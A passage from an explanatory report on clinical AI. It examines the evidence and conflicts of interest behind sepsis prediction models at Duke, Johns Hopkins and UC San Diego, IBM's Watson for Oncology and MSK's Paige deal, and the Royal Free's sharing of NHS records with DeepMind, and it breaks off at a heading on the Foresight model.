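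Duke's clinicians had the most influence over what happened after an alert. They asked the developers to prioritise positive predictive value (PPV), and they had a nurse, rather than the model, alert the doctor. The nurse, from the rapid response team that handles emergencies throughout the hospital, followed the patients on a tablet and phoned an emergency physician about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk of it. The physician had to confirm the diagnosis before the patient went on the treatment list.

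The team set the threshold so that one nurse would get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check it. During a three-month silent trial in a department with roughly 200 visits a day, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk. Staff kept changing the process after launch. At first, the rapid response nurse passed messages through a charge nurse, but the team soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

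The main test of the model outside Duke took place at Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran the model on records of 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, which suggests that the model also ranks patients well at hospitals other than the one that built it.

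This external validation was not independent. Seven of the 15 authors had also co-written Duke's 2020 paper on putting the model into use. One of the seven, Suresh Balu, is executive director of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which led the project. The institute's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists the validation study's first author, Bruno Valan, among the institute's scholars.

Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so on average across thresholds, only about 18% to 25% of flagged patients had sepsis.

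### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

A research group led by the computer scientist Suchi Saria built TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, and trained it on five years of records from three hospitals. Researchers had more say over its sepsis label than they did at Duke. Saria, Katharine Henry and three colleagues had developed their own method of identifying sepsis in records, which accounts for other illnesses that can look like it.

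Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that doctors wanted to check a sepsis alert against something they could see at the bedside, so the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. Doctors got less warning time but were less likely to dismiss the alert. After an alert, the doctor opened a page in the patient's record to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived.

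Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Its sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 38% isn't comparable with the PPVs from tests of Epic's model, because the clinicians who judged whether each alert was correct had just seen the alert. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for sepsis, gives the system's PPV as about 27%.

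Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. All of them preferred TREWS to the alert it had replaced, which flagged patients by fixed rules and kept repeating after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. Most couldn't explain how the new model worked but used it anyway. Staff who agreed to discuss the system with its developers' colleagues may have liked it more than others did.

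### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

COMPOSER's developers, who worked in biomedical informatics and emergency medicine, chose a label based on the Sepsis-3 definition. The model predicts whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours. At UC San Diego, the alert goes to emergency nurses, who involve a doctor if they agree that the patient may have sepsis.

The developers dealt with false alarms by letting the model withhold a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that compares each new patient's data with the data used to develop the model. If the two differ too much, perhaps because of a typing error or an unusual illness, the software marks the case as indeterminate. The study drew on 515,720 patients from two health systems. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived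 surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a later study that used the model, reports an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments.

A newer version adds a large language model for patients whose scores fall in an uncertain range. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how this second model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and alcohol withdrawal. Papareddy and colleagues report a PPV of 32% to 36% and a sensitivity of 68% to 72% for this version in an early pilot.

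### Why the AUROCs can't rank these models

The figures for all three models look better than those for Epic's, whose second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 in its largest outside test. But an AUROC depends on which patients are in the test as well as on the model. Suppose a model scores a patient with sepsis above a seriously ill patient without it 75% of the time, and above someone with a sprained ankle 99% of the time. The AUROC is the average over all the patients without sepsis:

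AUROC = (share seriously ill × 0.75) + (share with minor problems × 0.99)

| Patients without sepsis | Seriously ill | Minor problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Emergency department, mixed | 50% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Emergency department, mostly minor cases | 20% | 80% | 0.94 |

The same model can score anywhere from mediocre to excellent depending on which patients it is tested on. This matters for Sepsis Watch because Duke admitted fewer than half of the adults who came to its emergency department in the months before launch. Michigan's test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model included only hospitalized patients.

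Differing definitions of sepsis also make the models hard to compare. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition changed the AUROC of Epic's model by 0.09. Papareddy and colleagues report that the AUROC of TREWS was 0.97 in its developers' internal validation and 0.88 in prospective use. A fair ranking would require running all the models on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same rule about which scores count. The main results for the hospital-built models also come from their own developers, whereas several outside teams have tested Epic's.

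### The evidence on deaths

The best-known result for TREWS comes from a five-hospital study by Roy Adams and colleagues. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower relative risk of dying in hospital than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an absolute difference of 3.3 percentage points.

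The study compared fast responses with slow ones, and every patient in it had TREWS. Doctors may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious, and obvious cases may be easier to treat. Suppose TREWS flags 100 patients with clear signs of sepsis, of whom 10 will die, and 100 with confusing signs, of whom 20 will die. Assume that the speed of the response makes no difference. If doctors quickly confirm 80 of the clear cases and 40 of the confusing ones, the results are:

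| Response | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 120 | 16 | 13.3% |
| Later | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |

The death rate is 24% lower with a fast response, even though the alert prevented no deaths. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how ill a patient looked to the doctor. One emergency physician at Hopkins told Henry's interviewers that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and statistical adjustment has the same limit.

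Papareddy and colleagues similarly criticize an evaluation of TREWS for having no control group without the system. They also cite later concerns that the analysis excluded false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. Without the false detections, the study can't show whether alerts led to unnecessary treatment. Some later descriptions omit these cautions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, calls the research a trial that showed reduced mortality. Its broader argument is more careful, crediting clinicians' involvement for much of TREWS's better record but noting that the system also differs from Epic's model in its data, target and setting.

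COMPOSER's developers compared sepsis deaths before and after they introduced the model in two emergency departments, and found a 17% relative fall. This design avoids the problem of fast and slow responders, but staffing, treatment and the mix of patients can all change over the same period. Hospitals also tend to start projects after bad results. Suppose a hospital's death rate from sepsis averages 10% but varies between 8% and 12% from year to year. If the hospital introduces a model after a 12% year and the rate returns to its average, the rate falls by 17% even if the model has no effect.

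The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that its sepsis prediction system, Sepsis Watch, has increased compliance with SEP-1, Medicare's measure of sepsis care, by 89% since 2018 and cut the ratio of observed to expected deaths by 27%. Analysts calculate expected deaths from patients' recorded illnesses, so more thorough record-keeping can lower the ratio even if the same number of people die.

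Sendak and colleagues decided against randomising patients because the same few trained nurses would have handled both groups and might have carried habits from one to the other. Instead, they registered a before-and-after study with SEP-1 compliance as its main outcome and deaths as a secondary one, and planned to check for overtreatment. They also suggested that a later trial could randomise whole sites.

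Only three of the 11 studies in the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* examined effects on care rather than only accuracy. One was a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters of patients to either alerts from another sepsis model or usual care. With the alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that the alerts sped up treatment, but faster treatment doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

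### Licences, shares and careers

Academic inventors can profit from these models. Duke licensed Sepsis Watch to a start-up, Cohere Med, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The disclosures in Duke's papers name several authors as inventors and state that they hold no shares in the company, but the inventors may still receive part of the licence fees.

The ties at Johns Hopkins are closer. Scientific American reports that Saria founded Bayesian Health, which now sells the technology. According to the disclosures in the TREWS outcome papers, Saria and the university both own shares in Bayesian Health, and Saria, Henry and the university can receive revenue from its licence. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement, but as a shareholder it had a financial interest in the outcome.

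Bayesian Health also led and managed the deployment at every test site, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner*, so a company whose value depended on the results was running the system under study. The same page links to a Johns Hopkins article whose headline credits the AI with preventing "hundreds of deaths", which is more than a comparison of response times can support. This doesn't show that anyone altered the findings, but it does mean that a team with no stake in the company needs to repeat the study.

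Shashikumar and Shamim Nemati of UC San Diego, who both helped develop COMPOSER, are among the founders of Healcisio, a company set up to sell decision-support software. They state in their disclosures that the company complies with the university's conflict-of-interest policies.

Teams that hold no shares still need funding. An article in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) argues that the institute's staff and systems took a decade to build and discusses threats to them. An institute in that position has a reason to present its best-known model favourably. The report also describes some of the institute's newer software as having licensing potential, and Duke already licenses one product, a patient-record search tool, to other health systems.

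### What a community hospital needs

Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the many students and clinical fellows who helped. Sendak and colleagues note that this was much more effort than an earlier, simpler model had required, and that model had cost an estimated $220,000. Some of the work produced systems that Duke could reuse, but a hospital with no data scientists would have to start from scratch.

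In 2021, Summa's existing tool produced as many as 80,000 sepsis flags a month, and clinicians often ignored them, according to Aguilar (2025), in *Microsoft AI hype & sepsis algorithms are hard*. Good results on old records were not enough for Summa to start using Sepsis Watch. In STAT's *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that IT staff must build new connections to supply the model with live data, which differ greatly from archived records. Clinical leaders must also decide who receives each alert and what that person should do.

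Duke's sepsis model needed custom software to pull data from Epic's system every five minutes, a monitoring page to catch faulty inputs, a nurse to cover the tablet on each 12-hour shift, and a committee to approve changes. When Duke Regional Hospital started using version 2.0 in June 2024, the system paged staff 614 times in the first 60 days, or about ten times a day, and someone had to answer each page.

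The model is harder to retrain if it works. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records would learn to stop flagging patients like the ones it had helped. Sendak and colleagues describe this feedback as an unsolved research problem, so a small hospital can't expect its IT department to fix it.

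Weissman adds that without significant investment, hospitals like Summa will struggle to show whether alerts change treatment or outcomes. Duke offers some help through the Health AI Partnership, a network that advises low-resource hospitals and clinics on adopting AI. Its first group included five health systems.

Most hospitals find it easier to buy a model than to build one, because a vendor can spread the cost of engineers over many customers. Even some large systems prefer to buy. Cleveland Clinic, which has 23 hospitals and more than 6,600 salaried physicians and researchers, announced in September 2025 that it was expanding its rollout of Bayesian Health's sepsis platform (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). Bayesian Health's technology began in a university, but its customers are buying a commercial product and need the same independent evidence that they would ask of Epic.

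## Memorial Sloan Kettering's ventures with IBM and Paige

Johns Hopkins and some of its researchers hold shares in the company that sells their sepsis model. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a non-profit hospital in New York, had business ties to two other well-known AI ventures. Its doctors trained Watson for Oncology, software that IBM sold to recommend cancer treatments. The hospital also gave Paige, a start-up founded by three MSK insiders, exclusive rights to its archive of 25 million tissue slides in return for shares.

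### How MSK's doctors trained Watson

IBM and MSK agreed in 2012 to train Watson to help treat cancer patients. A nurse or doctor entered a patient's details, and the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's republication of a September 2017 STAT investigation.

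MSK's doctors chose which treatments IBM's software recommended for which patients. The software searched medical journals only for articles to display beside those recommendations. An IBM sales representative nevertheless said it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care.

STAT reporters watched three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the software for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what the software should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the radiation specialist complained of a lack of evidence. The doctors went ahead anyway because they had to give the software an answer.

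Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. He wanted doctors who rarely see a particular cancer to benefit from that experience. This is a reasonable aim, because specialist opinion is often the best guide where trials are lacking. But the training ignored how long patients survived, so the software couldn't be used to check whether the specialists were right.

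### Invented patients

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in mid-2017. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, and many of the training cases were "synthetic", made up by MSK doctors and IBM engineers. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians.

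MSK replied that the developers had started with real records in 2014, but IBM then decided that invented cases resembling groups of MSK patients would work better. The hospital said that old records reflect old standards of care, and that an invented case can include several treatment options, while a real record shows only the one the patient received. The first point is strong, given that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, according to Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer.

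Real records might not have been enough either. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which treatments worked for whom. The center spent $60 million on the project before shelving it.

Invented patients are a practical way to collect doctors' current advice for software that passes it on. But they have no outcomes, so the cases add no evidence beyond the doctors' opinions. There were also few cases for the variety of patients. Four stages of cancer, three treatment histories and three yes-or-no test results already make 96 combinations, or about one for each ovarian case.

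IBM described the training differently in public. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, said the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that using the software was like "a worldwide consultation".

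MSK's doctors knew how the product was trained, and the hospital's name helped sell it. Its chief executive, Craig Thompson, discussed the partnership at a briefing for IBM's investors, according to the trade magazine MM&M. After STAT obtained the presentations, an MSK spokeswoman said that the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK" and couldn't replace a doctor, which customers needed to know before they bought it.

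Watson for Oncology was industry-driven because IBM controlled its release and the claims about it, even though clinicians decided what it recommended. Being trained by eminent doctors didn't make those claims accurate.

### What IBM heard from its customers

Norden's slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the software recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal haemorrhage. MSK said it believed that this was a system test and that no real patient had received the recommendation. The slides didn't mention any harm to patients.

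IBM told Fortune (2018) that STAT's report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The company said 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products and that it had released 11 updates in a year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. The presentations were a year old by then, so some of the faults may have been fixed.

Norden's criticism carries weight because he was telling colleagues what they didn't want to hear. He had an interest of his own, though it may have arisen later. Among other remedies, he suggested more work with Cota, a cancer-data company that was developing a joint product with IBM, and he left IBM to join Cota that August.

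Hospitals that bought the software also had mixed motives. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that it would improve, but couldn't use it for most cases. A hospital can gain from advertising a well-known AI system even if its oncologists learn nothing from it.

According to the slides, IBM's studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden also warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and could seriously harm the business. In public, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the software, saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor, because someone who jumps without a parachute will almost certainly die, whereas patients treated without Watson would still have had an oncologist's advice.

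### Why agreement with doctors is a weak test

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of patients for whom the software and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. IBM advertised that a hospital in Bangalore had rates of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer. A high rate is some evidence that the software's advice isn't wildly wrong, but it cannot show that patients benefit.

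Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. The table compares three systems that advise on the same patients.

| System | Doctors' mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Agreement with doctors | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Improves on the doctors | 15 | 5 | 80% | 90 |
| Makes only new mistakes | 0 | 20 | 80% | 60 |

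The system that always agrees with the doctors helps nobody. The other two agree with the doctors equally often, but one is right about 30 more patients than the other.

Researchers can also define agreement loosely. Fierce Biotech reported 90% agreement for 638 breast cancer patients in India, but only 80% for cancers that hadn't spread and 45% for those that had. Every patient belongs to one of those two groups, so the overall rate couldn't exceed 80% if all three figures used the same definition. The 90% must therefore use a looser one.

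Studies usually count a doctor's choice of treatment as agreeing with Watson even if Watson listed it only "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies with full figures for 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was in Watson's recommended group for 55% of patients and in the "for consideration" group for another 29%. Watson advised against it for 10% and didn't offer it for 6%. Agreement was therefore 84% by the usual count, but 55% if only recommended treatments are included. Two studies led by an oncologist at Manipal Hospitals in India, which used the product, supplied 1,000 of the patients.

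Watson's agreement with doctors also depends on where they work. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a trial at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen with 31 virtual patients. About a third of Watson's recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish oncologists thought the software gave too much weight to American studies, some of which they considered biased. The hospital decided not to buy it. Nobody compared patient outcomes under the two approaches, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the Danes were right and MSK wrong.

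Local habits explain much of the disagreement in China as well. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found that Watson and the doctors agreed on 54.5% of 235 patients with stomach cancer. The doctors had given 55 of the patients a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson didn't offer. Adding it to Watson's options would have raised agreement to 77.9% without changing anyone's treatment. The manager of the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok said that his doctors saw little point in teaching the software their own methods and then getting them back as advice.

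Tian and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's options survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The doctors had treated all these patients without Watson's advice, so the difference does not show that using Watson improved survival. More of the matching group had early cancer (21% at stage I or II, against 8%), but the survival difference remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, so the matching treatments may have been better.

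IBM funded the fairest comparison of Watson with doctors. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) compared Watson's options with the choices of doctors at Bumrungrad. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both without knowing which was which, so the study could show that the doctors were wrong, which a study of agreement could not.

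Of 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 (24%) and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%). "Acceptable" still meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. The researchers included only patients for whom Watson's options were available in Thailand, which probably helped the software. The abstract emphasizes that Watson's options were "generally consistent" with oncologists' recommendations, but the paper reports the less favorable numbers in full.

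A better test is whether doctors do better with the software than without it. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a cancer team changed 5% of its decisions for complex breast cancer cases after using Watson, and the team's adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This suggests that Watson affected care, though not necessarily survival.

The software may have been most useful at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed its suggestions almost every time, and Bumrungrad's programme manager, whose company owned most of the hospital, called it incredibly beneficial. MSK's advice could well be better than a generalist's, as Seidman hoped. But generalists are less likely to catch an error like the bevacizumab recommendation, so hospitals like this one had the greatest need for evidence on outcomes.

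IBM discontinued the product in 2020, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data businesses to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

### The exclusive licence to Paige

By 2018, MSK was taking shares in companies that used its data. In November 2017, it had received a stake in Cota as part of a deal for Cota to help analyse MSK's patient records. Becker's Hospital Review reported concerns about whether the hospital's leaders could judge Cota's software objectively.

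Paige, a larger venture, makes software that reads images of the thin slices of tissue pathologists examine to diagnose cancer. The software needed many images with reliable diagnoses. In February 2018 the company announced $25 million in funding, exclusive rights to MSK's slide library, and exclusive access to the hospital's inventions in computer-based pathology (*Paige.AI Lands $25 Million Series A Financing and 25 Million Slides* (2018)).

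That September, ProPublica and The New York Times revealed who owned Paige. The hospital owned about 9%. The founders, who also held shares, were David Klimstra, chairman of pathology; Thomas Fuchs, head of a pathology research laboratory; and Norman Selby, a member of the executive committee of the hospital's board. Three other board members had also invested.

MSK hadn't invited competing bids or commissioned an independent valuation of the archive. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said the hospital had relied on some of the investors to set a value, with guidance from hedge fund managers on its board. Investors in Paige gained from a low price for the licence, which was against the hospital's interest. If the licence was worth $10 million more than Paige gave for it, the hospital would recover $0.9 million of that through its 9% stake, and the other shareholders would gain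 $9.1 million.

Beattie defended the deal as a last resort, saying "We were desperate." He said that the venture was unusually risky and that board members invested only after the hospital had failed to find outside investors. But Klimstra told colleagues that Google had twice asked for access to the slides and that the hospital had refused. Beattie said the hospital had never had serious talks with Google. Open bidding would have shown whether anyone else was willing to pay.

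Memorial Sloan Kettering argued that no single institution could afford to turn the research into a product. It said that the physical slides stayed at the hospital and that Paige received only digital images and diagnoses, without patients' identities. Insiders with an interest in Paige couldn't take part in the hospital's decisions about the company. Any income from the shares would go back into research, with special consideration for the pathology department.

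These safeguards are substantial, but excluding insiders from decisions has limits when their colleagues on the board make those decisions. Exclusivity created another conflict because MSK, as a shareholder, gained if rival companies couldn't learn from its archive, while patients would benefit from the best software regardless of who made it. The exclusivity didn't cover slides from federally funded research.

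The hospital's pathologists objected strongly. Although clinicians had led the venture, most of those whose work it used had no say in it, and some pathologists learned of the deal only from the public announcement. The pathologists had built up the archive and its diagnoses over 60 years, and now a few founders held shares in a company that depended on that work. Some also asked whether patients had agreed to this use of their images. Marc Rosenblum, a former chairman of the department, said he wasn't seeking money but felt that the leadership hadn't been open or given the pathologists enough credit.

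### New rules on conflicts

The Paige scandal was one of several at MSK that autumn. The chief medical officer, José Baselga, resigned after reports that he had failed to disclose in dozens of journal articles millions of dollars in payments from companies. He had also chaired Paige's scientific advisory board. Klimstra said he would give up his shares in Paige.

In January 2019 MSK barred its top executives from the boards of drug and health companies, ProPublica reported. It also permanently barred its board members from investing in start-ups it helped found, a rule that would have blocked some of the Paige investments. Employees who represent the hospital on a company's board can no longer accept shares or other personal payment from that company.

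The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton interviewed 36 people and examined 25,000 documents for the hospital. MSK declined to release the findings, but ProPublica obtained a recording of an April 2019 staff meeting at which Mark Goodman, a partner at the firm, summarised them. He said the review had found serious failures to follow the conflict-of-interest policies, but no intentional misconduct and no harm to patients or research. He didn't specify which deals were at fault, so it is unclear from his summary whether the Paige licence was one of them.

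The review also found that from 2014, senior executives no longer had to submit their outside interests to the hospital's conflict committee, because its members reported to them. The general counsel's office took over reviewing executives' interests without setting up formal procedures. MSK responded with regular audits, public disclosure of researchers' financial interests and a board committee on conflicts, which its policy had already required. The hospital itself may still own shares in companies that use its data.

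### Paige's products and sale

The pathologists' work produced usable data. A 2019 study in *Nature Medicine*, which supported Paige's technology, used a "weakly supervised" method, in which a model learns from the whole-slide diagnoses that pathologists record in ordinary practice, so nobody has to outline each tumour by hand. According to Imaging Technology News (2019), MSK did all the data collection and analysis. Because the hospital owned part of Paige, the study wasn't an independent evaluation.

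Paige later obtained several regulatory clearances in the United States and Europe, including for tools that help diagnose prostate cancer, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *$81M Acquisition Signals Push Toward Scalable Oncology AI*. One clearance was the FDA's first for an AI application in pathology. Watson for Oncology had advised on treatment, where experts often disagree and outcomes take years to emerge. Paige's diagnostic tools had a narrower task, and pathologists could check their output against the tissue.

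In 2024 Paige released two general-purpose pathology models, Virchow and PRISM, for other researchers to adapt. The company had developed them with Microsoft from 1.5 million MSK slides. This gave outsiders some benefit from the archive, though a finished model is less useful than the images themselves.

Tempus, a listed company that sells data and AI for cancer care, bought Paige in August 2025 for $81.25 million, mostly in its own shares (Tempus, 2025). It also took over Paige's remaining commitment to buy cloud computing from Microsoft. If MSK had kept its 9% stake, it would have been worth about $7.3 million, but later funding may have diluted it. The modest price supports Beattie's view that the venture was risky, but it doesn't show that the hospital got a fair deal in 2018. The fairness of that deal depends on what other buyers would have offered at the time.

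Tempus gained a dataset of almost 7 million slide images with clinical information, which its founder, Eric Lefkofsky, credited to Paige's relationship with MSK. He expects the data to help all of Tempus's AI work, including what he says will be the largest general-purpose cancer model yet. MSK's new conflict rules apply to its own staff and board and give its pathologists no say over what Tempus builds.

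## NHS patient records, DeepMind and the Foresight model

Two projects in England, one built by a company and one led by public institutions, used patient records from the UK's public health service (the NHS) without asking the patients first. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, gave about 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, for an app that warns of kidney injury. Years later, university researchers trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people, including family doctors' data that the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research.

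### The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind

The Royal Free trust signed its agreement with Google on 30 September 2015. The legal blog Inside Privacy describes the shared patient records as partial but identifiable. According to a case summary by Sprintlaw, they covered people who had attended Royal Free hospitals in the previous five years or whose blood tests the trust's laboratories had processed. The trust sent a first batch in October 2015 and then supplied new data through a live feed, according to Pitt-Payne and Kosmin's (2024) account of a later lawsuit.

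The app, Streams, was designed to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects up to 15% of adults admitted to UK hospitals. Failing kidneys let creatinine, a waste product, build up in the blood. NHS England had already told hospitals to use a standard algorithm that detects changes in a patient's creatinine. According to the study protocol, *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway*, Streams applied that algorithm and sent alerts with a graph of earlier results to specialists' phones. DeepMind therefore didn't need to train a model on the patients' records to make the app work.

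The trust argued that it had legally shared the records for direct care. NHS staff can assume that a patient who accepts treatment also accepts the sharing it requires, so they don't ask permission each time they send a blood sample to a laboratory. But DeepMind first used the records to test whether the app was safe, and most of the 1.6 million people weren't being treated for kidney injury. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, told the trust in 2017 that patients wouldn't reasonably have expected this use.

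The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, agreed that the trust was at fault. In its July 2017 announcement, *Royal Free - Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law*, the ICO said the trust hadn't adequately told patients about the test. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017) counted breaches of at least four of the Data Protection Act's principles. The ICO made the trust sign a commitment to change its practices but didn't fine it, and Streams could keep using the data. Allen & Overy, another law firm, thought a fine would have been hard to justify because it required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

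There is a reasonable case for giving such an app a lot of data, because it needs earlier blood results to spot a change and a hospital can't know who will be admitted next. That case is stronger for a live system than for a safety test. DeepMind used mock data when it tested the app's design with clinicians, so at least some testing didn't need real patient data.

The ICO found against the hospital trust because of how the law divides responsibility between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an independent review had cleared DeepMind because it was only a processor. The trust was responsible for protecting the records, but it also wanted the app, which gave it a reason to share them.

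### A lawsuit for 1.6 million people

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information, on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had shared. The High Court rejected the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024, as Tobin (2024) reported in *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal*.

Prismall had brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole group. All members must have the same interest, so the court asks whether even the member with the weakest case could win. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls this member the "lowest common denominator" claimant. Suppose one patient's record shows HIV treatment, and another's shows only a visit for a sprained wrist that he had already described online. The first patient might win alone,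 but a representative claim can rely only on facts true of both.

The Court of Appeal held that some of the 1.6 million patients had no realistic prospect of showing that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, or that the intrusion was more than trivial, according to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*. It added that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted in Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). The court did not rule that the trust had shared the records lawfully, and the ICO's finding stands. But the decision leaves patients with little chance of suing as a group, and few would risk the cost of suing alone.

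### Whether Streams helped patients

Even if the trust broke the law, the app could still have been useful to its doctors. The main evidence on its usefulness comes from Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*. DeepMind staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, co-wrote the study, although it is sometimes called independent. As safeguards, the researchers published their plan in advance, the analysis took place at University College London (UCL), and an independent committee that included a patient reviewed it.

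Researchers studied emergency patients who arrived with kidney injury at the Royal Free Hospital before and after it introduced the Streams app in May 2017. They also followed patients at Barnet General Hospital, which belongs to the same trust but didn't have the app. Junior doctors who weren't involved in the project read a sample of the Royal Free's case notes to see how quickly staff had acted.

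| Care at the Royal Free | Before Streams | With Streams |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injuries staff failed to recognise | 33 of 266 (12.4%) | 8 of 242 (3.3%) |
| Median time to stop or adjust harmful drugs | 208 minutes | 145 minutes |
| Median time to treat infection or fluid loss | 114 minutes | 100 minutes |

The first two improvements were statistically significant, but the third could be due to chance. Connell and colleagues found no immediate change in the main outcome, which was whether patients' kidneys had recovered by the time they left hospital. The odds of recovery were 1.03 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.87, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

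Recovery rates at the Royal Free began to improve week by week after Streams launched, but the change in trend didn't differ significantly from that at Barnet, the comparison hospital. The researchers also couldn't separate the app's effect from that of the specialist team and treatment protocol introduced with it. An earlier randomised trial of kidney alerts sent by text message, without such a team, found no improvement in care or outcomes.

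A companion study, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, suggests that by the time a patient with an injured kidney reaches the emergency department, it may be too late to prevent much of the harm. That is plausible, but it would make the app less valuable for those patients. The evidence supports the claim that Streams and its team noticed kidney injury more reliably, but not yet that more patients recovered.

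### How Foresight learned from national records

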